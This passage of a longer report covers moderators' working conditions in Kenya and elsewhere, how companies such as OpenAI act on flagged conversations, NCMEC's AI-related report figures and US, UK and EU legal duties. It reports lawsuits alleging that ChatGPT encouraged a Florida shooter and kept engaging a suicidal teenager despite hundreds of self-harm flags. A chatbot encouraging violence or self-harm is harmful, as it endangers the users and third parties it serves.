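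The workers earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). One told Perrigo he had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of a sexual act with an animal in front of a child. He called the work "torture" and said he read such passages all week.

OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers had helped to build the tool. Sama later began a trial project for OpenAI with images, some of them illegal under US law, and then cancelled all its work for the company. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* reports that Sama gave the content and legal concerns as its reasons. Employees heard instead that Sama wanted to avoid more bad publicity after an investigation into its earlier moderation work for Facebook. Sama denied wrongdoing in the Facebook work and said it put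 employees' health and well-being first.

#### Organising and lawsuits

By October 2023, people who had worked on ChatGPT were organising in Nairobi alongside moderators for TikTok and Meta (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). More than 150 moderators formed the African Content Moderators Union.

The later lawsuits mainly concern moderation for Meta. In December 2024, the *Guardian* reported that doctors had diagnosed severe PTSD in more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each. One alleges abuse, intimidation and the dismissal of anyone who did not comply.

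In April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). By November it was closing down and selling its assets, and it blamed lawsuits in a letter to creditors (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). Workers who win in court may therefore find little money left at Sama, so it matters more whether Meta is responsible for people its contractors employed. Ngugi (2026) raised that question again the same month in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

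### Moderators far from home

Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed 15 moderators who had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok, mostly through outsourcing companies in African countries other than their own. Some job advertisements had mentioned customer service or translation. One moderator learned what the job involved only on the first day of training, and another said the training videos contained no violence.

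Employers brought moderators in on short-term permits that ran out before their contracts did. The longer permits never arrived, so many moderators worked on expired ones. One man said that his heart failed whenever he saw a police officer. Without valid papers, moderators also could not take the yearly trip home that their employers were supposed to pay for. One interviewee linked this to the suicide of a Nigerian colleague, who he said had been trying to go home for some time.

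These accounts come from a small group, but they resemble reports from elsewhere. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) spoke to about 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries and repeatedly heard of high demands, low wages and insecure work. But low pay cannot fully explain poor health. Gauthier and colleagues found that US moderators were as likely to score above the cut-off for PTSD as international moderators, although most of the US group earned at least $90,000 a year and most of the international group earned no more than $30,000.

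### Which protections have evidence behind them

*Behind the screen*, from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), lists limits on exposure, breaks, psychological support and worker involvement among the measures that can help moderators. In UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, 81% of 206 moderators said their employer needed to do more for their mental health.

AURA respondents who worked for longer stretches tended to find blurring more useful. But a former TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that a tool for greying out part of an image made her miss violations and lowered her accuracy. The best design probably lets moderators start with a blurred image and reveal as much as they need to make a decision. Neither blurring nor greyscale helps people who have to read text, as the Sama workers did.

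**Exposure limits.** An earlier survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, found that distress rose with the frequency of exposure, and the African survey found the same. Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between distress and daily hours of exposure, but their moderators typically spent only two to three hours a day on distressing material, probably because employers capped it, so the study could not measure the effect of eight hours. The results support a cap but suggest that reducing already limited exposure will not solve everything. In both of Gauthier and colleagues' groups, a worse workplace culture was associated with more severe depression.

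Rotating moderators between subjects makes sense, and Pendse and colleagues recommend it because social workers benefit from a varied caseload. Gauthier and colleagues suggest studying how to group and time distressing material, which indicates that researchers know little about the best schedule.

AURA respondents rated professional support among their most useful ways of coping. All 15 African interviewees found their employer's counselling programme unhelpful, and they believed that counsellors passed private information to managers. One calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day on a shift of more than 200. Pendse and colleagues cite research that linked lower distress to talking with coworkers but not to using mental health services. People in distress are more likely to seek help, so that result does not prove that counselling fails.

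TaskUs, an outsourcing company, tracked 311 moderators in its own resilience programme for 18 months and published the results in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*. Because all of them took part in the programme, even stable scores would not show how they would have fared without it. An independent trial with a comparison group would be far more convincing. Meanwhile, the clearest improvement would be to provide counsellors who know about trauma and do not report to the moderators' employer.

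### How automation can leave the hardest cases

Software can reduce the number of items moderators review without reducing the number that are distressing. Suppose ten moderators review 1,000 items a day, 100 of them distressing, and the company installs a filter that correctly handles 800 of the harmless items but none of the distressing ones.

| | Before | After, with ten moderators | After, with two moderators |
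|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Items per moderator | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Distressing items per moderator | 10 | 10 | 50 |

If the company keeps all ten moderators, each sees as many distressing items as before but has more time for each one. If it keeps only two, each reviews as many items as before, but five times as many of them are distressing. The filter is equally accurate in both cases, so the effect on moderators depends on how the company uses the time the filter saves.

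Automation protects people best when it removes the worst material, as hash matching can do with known abuse images. African moderators wanted software to handle the most extreme posts and sort the rest by type, so they would know what to expect. One suggested longer breaks for the few people who still check the dangerous queues.

Pendse and colleagues expect automated red-teaming attacks to cover familiar harms and leave people with stranger and more disturbing ones. This prediction follows from the reason companies still use human testers, which is to find what the software misses.

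### What poor conditions do to the results

Long exposure to harmful material may change how people judge it. One AURA interviewee said becoming hardened to it "can cloud" judgement. A hardened rater might, for example, label a real threat as a mild insult. Exhaustion could also make testers less inventive. Pendse and colleagues cite research linking persistent stress to lower creativity, but leave its effect on red teaming to future research.

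Quotas can reward the wrong behaviour. A TikTok moderator described finishing his videos early and then refreshing an empty queue, because managers sent warnings if his recorded activity fell too low. Recorded activity doesn't measure whether a moderator's decisions are right. When the queue is never empty, pressure for speed leaves moderators less time to check context, such as whether a slur is being quoted.

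Secrecy keeps problems from the people who could fix them. Non-disclosure agreements stop moderators from discussing their work outside the company. When platform representatives visited, managers chose quiet employees to meet them, and one former moderator said that a manager would even follow the visitor to the toilet. A platform that relies on such visits could miss an unworkable rule or an expired permit. Access alone isn't enough, though, since another moderator complained directly to a platform's representatives and saw no change.

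High turnover removes moderators who have learned to recognise coded language. About half of the African moderators surveyed had two years' experience or less, and one interviewee described colleagues who got two days' notice that their contracts would not be renewed. In the AURA workshops, participants complained that their skills led to few other jobs.

Bad conditions could plausibly produce bad labels in these ways, but the evidence is mostly testimony, and none of these studies counted errors. Companies could do so fairly easily, because many already mix items with known answers into raters' work. They could compare mistakes early and late in a shift, before and after a change in quotas, and between new and experienced staff.

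## Reports, human review and legal duties after release

Once a product is public, a moderator's mistake can close an innocent person's account, put their name in a police file or leave someone in danger without help. What happens after something is flagged depends partly on the company's rules and partly on the law.

### From a flag to a closed account

The mildest response is to block one message or answer. This takes effect immediately, but the user can try again in different words. A company can also show a warning, send the case to a reviewer, restrict or close the account, or report the user to the authorities. Software can safely handle the milder steps because wrongly blocking a message does the user little harm. The case for having a person decide is stronger when the consequences are more serious.

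In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI announced a sequence of this kind on 16 November 2026 for ChatGPT users who try to find CSAM. According to Newsroom America, ChatGPT interrupts the attempt with a warning that explains the consequences and tells the user where to get help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and locks the user out of ChatGPT for 24 hours, though they can still reach specialist support. If the user keeps trying, OpenAI may impose longer suspensions and eventually close the account or report the user to the authorities.

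The warning is partly meant to change behaviour. OpenAI took advice from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, and two academics independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. Someone at an early stage may accept help, whereas an immediate ban might only send them to another service. A determined offender, however, loses only one day.

OpenAI has a stricter rule for making or uploading CSAM. It wrote in 2025 that it reported to NCMEC every upload of CSAM and every request for it, and immediately banned the account. A request to find abusive pictures may be hard to tell from a request to make them, so two users with similar prompts could receive very different treatment.

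Businesses that build on OpenAI's models have to handle misuse by their own users. If OpenAI finds a user trying to generate or upload CSAM, it tells the business, which can ban the person. OpenAI bans businesses that fail to fix a persistent problem. It recommends that businesses scramble each user's email address or username into a code and attach it to that user's requests, so that misuse can be traced to one person. One user's abuse is then less likely to interrupt service for everyone else. OpenAI also advises businesses to decide in advance who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent cases and who may take action against an account.

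Users can appeal when OpenAI bans them after a review for violence, but its 2025 description of CSAM enforcement mentions no appeal. Appeals are especially difficult in CSAM cases because the user may no longer be able to see the removed conversation and cannot lawfully send the company another copy of a disputed image. A fair appeal would need a second reviewer with access to the original record. If that reviewer reversed the ban, the company should also correct any report it had sent, because the user would otherwise remain under suspicion.

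### Privacy and the cost of a wrong accusation

In human review, company staff read conversations that users probably thought were private. OpenAI says its child-safety experts review material only after a classifier flags it, and that only trained people on the responsible teams can see it. This limits what staff read, although software still scans everyone's messages and reviewers won't find abuse that the classifier missed.

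Even a very low error rate can affect many people. Suppose 100 million innocent people use a chatbot in a month and a classifier wrongly flags one in 100,000 of them, or 1,000 people. If reviewers clear 95% of those flagged, the other 50 still face a ban or a police report.

The *New York Times* described one such case in 2022. Google had reported a San Francisco father who photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

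Detailed reports help the police find children but can do more damage when they are wrong. OpenAI advises businesses to include as much information as possible, and NCMEC's form has fields for internet addresses and device numbers. OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a Technology Coalition programme through which companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation. Other companies could therefore repeat one company's error about a user unless they check the evidence themselves.

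Victims may also trigger the filters, because a child who describes abuse to a chatbot may use many of the same words as an offender. Pausing that child's account would cut off the conversation just as they asked for help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commissioned guidance from the Technology Coalition on how AI systems should respond to such disclosures.

### Flags without action: *Raine v. OpenAI*

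A company could avoid many wrongful accusations by acting on very few flags, but flags protect nobody unless someone acts on them. This is a central claim in the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed over his death against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025.

In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages in their son's conversations for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had allegedly recorded that he was 16. The parents say that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT refused his request for a picture of a famous person.

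If these allegations are true, most of the failure came after detection. A filter with higher recall would have produced more flags, but the existing flags had led to no intervention. The exception is the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed preparations for his suicide. The complaint says OpenAI's moderation service gave it a self-harm score of 0%. A system that judges a picture on its own can miss a danger that is obvious from months of conversation.

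The complaint also cites OpenAI's documentation as claiming up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. If one message in 1,000 concerns self-harm, a filter that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

All of this is the parents' account, which no court has confirmed. They say the scores came from monitoring that ran during the conversations. To test that claim, a court would need OpenAI's records of which systems were running, what they recorded at the time and whether any employee saw the results.

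OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing of 25 November 2025, it called the death a tragedy and said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

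Both sides could be right about the messages, since ChatGPT may have recommended help 100 times while OpenAI took no step outside the conversation. The legal dispute is about whether the company should have done more and whether its product caused the death.

A San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits over mental health harms, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the number at 12. The order covers how the court will manage the cases before trial and does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

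Other plaintiffs want companies to act on signs of danger to third parties. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against the company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those states had recently settled with Meta.

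### What NCMEC's AI figures count

NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025. The breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* shows that most of the 2025 reports did not concern generated abuse images, although many people have read the total as a count of such images. For example, WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a July 2026 press release about Gaussian probing, refers to 1.5 million reports "of AI-generated CSAM".

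| Subject of the 2025 reports | Number, at least |
|---|---:|
| Possible CSAM in training data, from Amazon | 1,100,000 |
| CSAM in training data, from other companies | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file and trying to generate CSAM with a prompt | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
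| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| Use of AI unclear | 133,000 |

Amazon thus sent nearly three-quarters of the reports. It had checked its AI training data against hashes of known CSAM. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had also set its matching threshold so low that a high percentage of the reports were false positives. Many of them may therefore not have involved abuse images.

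NCMEC could do little with the reports because they contained no usable information about offenders or victims. Amazon says it warned NCMEC of this in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the files nor their hashes, and that it learned about the false positives only in January 2026.

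The reporting form made the confusion worse because it has only one checkbox for generative AI. Companies tick it for old images in training data, newly generated images and prompts that ask for abuse material. Pfefferkorn wants separate options. NCMEC replied that it was working on a more detailed system, but that any form depends on what companies choose to enter.

The smaller figures also need care. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports about people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made CSAM. That total matches the sum of three rows in the table, and about four-fifths of it comes from the row for reports without text prompts. Without a prompt, it is hard to know whether the user wanted a new image, a description or something else. Only 7,000 reports clearly concern users who generated or possessed AI-made material.

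The problem appears to be growing even without Amazon's submissions. Excluding them, the 2025 total is roughly 330,000 to 400,000 reports, about five or six times the full 2024 total. Some of that increase may come from better detection and more reporting. OpenAI, for instance, made about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material*.

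Companies also fail to identify many generated images. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies marked just over 11,000. Counts based on the checkbox therefore overstate the number of generated images in Amazon's case and miss many in other reports. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM.

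### The legal duties

Some laws apply when a model generates content and others when a service distributes it. A law written for social media may not cover a picture generated in a private chatbot conversation, even if it would cover the same picture once the user posted it.

| Law | Start date | Main duty or offence | Generation or distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CSAM reporting law | In force; broader since 2024 | Report suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC | Both, once the company knows |
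| US Take It Down Act | Offences from May 2025; removal duty from 19 May 2026 | Remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request | Distribution |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Have safeguards against suicide and self-harm content in companion chatbots | Generation |
| UK Online Safety Act | Illegal-content duties from March 2025 | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | Mainly distribution |
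| UK Crime and Policing Act | Became law in April 2026 | Bans certain chatbots and "nudification" tools | Generation, and supply of the tools |
| EU Digital Services Act | Fully applicable from February 2024 | Handle reports of illegal content, explain decisions and allow complaints | Distribution |
| EU AI Act | In stages from 2025 | Mark generated content and report serious incidents | Mainly generation |

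#### The United States

The federal reporting law, section 2258A of the criminal code, requires companies to report suspected CSAM once they become aware of it. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking. The law does not require companies to search for any of this material or activity, so companies that search more take on more reporting work. More than 2,000 companies have registered with NCMEC, but just over 300 sent reports in 2025; the others may have found nothing or may not have searched.

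The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Its 48-hour removal rule covers websites and apps that mainly host content from users. A chatbot that shows a picture only to the person who requested it would normally fall outside that rule, but the rule would apply to images that Grok posts on X. The Act gives people no formal right to challenge the mistaken removal of their images.

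NCMEC runs an older, voluntary service that is also called Take It Down. People can use it to create hashes of sexual images of themselves taken before they were 18, and participating companies use the hashes to find copies. The service received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025.

California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, but not those used only for customer service. Operators must have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users to crisis services, and must publish details of it. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it's time to take a break. They must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing these users sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

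A duty to refer users to help may not be enough. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. The California law does not generally require a company to have a person read a flagged conversation or to contact anyone outside the company.

#### The United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content, search engines and pornography sites. A chatbot can fall within it if it is part of a social network or searches the web, but may not if it only talks to its user. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that Ofcom, the regulator, thought the Act probably already covered AI-generated content, but that doubts remained about some systems.

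The Crime and Policing Act, which also created the testing defence, addresses this gap by making it an offence to develop or supply chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, and by letting ministers make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. That power places no new duty on companies until ministers use it. The Act separately lets prosecutors hold a company responsible for an offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority.

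Ofcom is extending hash-matching requirements to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

#### The European Union

The Digital Services Act gives users the clearest rights when a platform removes their content or closes their account. The platform must normally explain its decision and give them at least six months to complain, free of charge. It cannot use software alone to decide the complaint. Very small platforms are exempt from the complaints rule. Companies that host users' content must also tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, which goes beyond the US duty to report child exploitation. The Act was written for content that users provide, so it is less clear how it applies to a private chatbot's own answers.

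The AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI and generators to mark their output were originally due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers have since worked on amendments, including a ban on tools that make fake nude images of real people and extra time for some existing generators, so the original date may not apply to every product.

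### How an incident becomes a test

The correction for a confirmed failure depends partly on whether the content policy allowed the output. Suppose reviewers find that a chatbot encouraged a user's eating disorder over three weeks, although no single message reached the filter's threshold. If the policy allowed the answers, policy writers have to change it first, since raters would otherwise keep approving such answers. If the policy already banned them, raters can label the whole conversation as harmful so that engineers can improve the filter.

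Testers can then write new conversations that develop in the same way and run them on every later version of the chatbot. They change the details to protect the user's privacy and to check that the fix works for more than the original wording. If the filter flagged the conversation but nobody read it, the company needs more reviewers or a different rule for handling flagged conversations, because retraining the model would not solve that problem.

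The allegations in the Raine case suggest one such rule, under which a company could send an account to a reviewer after ten self-harm flags in a week. By the complaint's figures, this rule would have selected Adam's account by April 2025. It would also select novelists and people discussing their recovery, so it should lead to a careful reading rather than an automatic ban.

A company cannot simply add illegal images to an ordinary test set, but it can feed their hashes back into its moderation system. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025, the list had more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it.

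OpenAI recommends regular testing to find gaps, and a new risk assessment whenever a high-risk feature changes. It has also published patterns of abuse that it found in live use, so that other companies can prepare for them. But reported incidents include only failures that a filter or user noticed, so a test set built entirely from them would omit the kinds of failure that those filters and users miss.

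### What outsiders can check

Companies often publish how many accounts they banned or how many reports they sent, as xAI did after the Grok scandal. NCMEC provides a partial check on those reports. It names companies that sent at least 100 reports in 2025 if more than half lacked the information needed to determine where the offence occurred. The list includes Amazon AI Services, xAI and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. NCMEC says reports from Amazon and xAI improved in early 2026.

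These counts do not show how many flags a person reviewed, how long users waited, how many bans were mistaken or how often a known failure happened again. A company could publish these missing figures without revealing any conversations. From July 2027, California will require annual reports on how often companion chatbots refer users to crisis services. A high number could mean that the safeguard works well or that many users in danger repeatedly received the same message.

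Lawsuits can uncover more. Adam Raine's parents say they learned of his conversations only by searching his devices after his death. The coordinated cases could require OpenAI to hand over internal records, including evidence of what its systems flagged and who saw it. The public may still see only part of that evidence. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) notes that such cases involve private information that needs sensitive handling.
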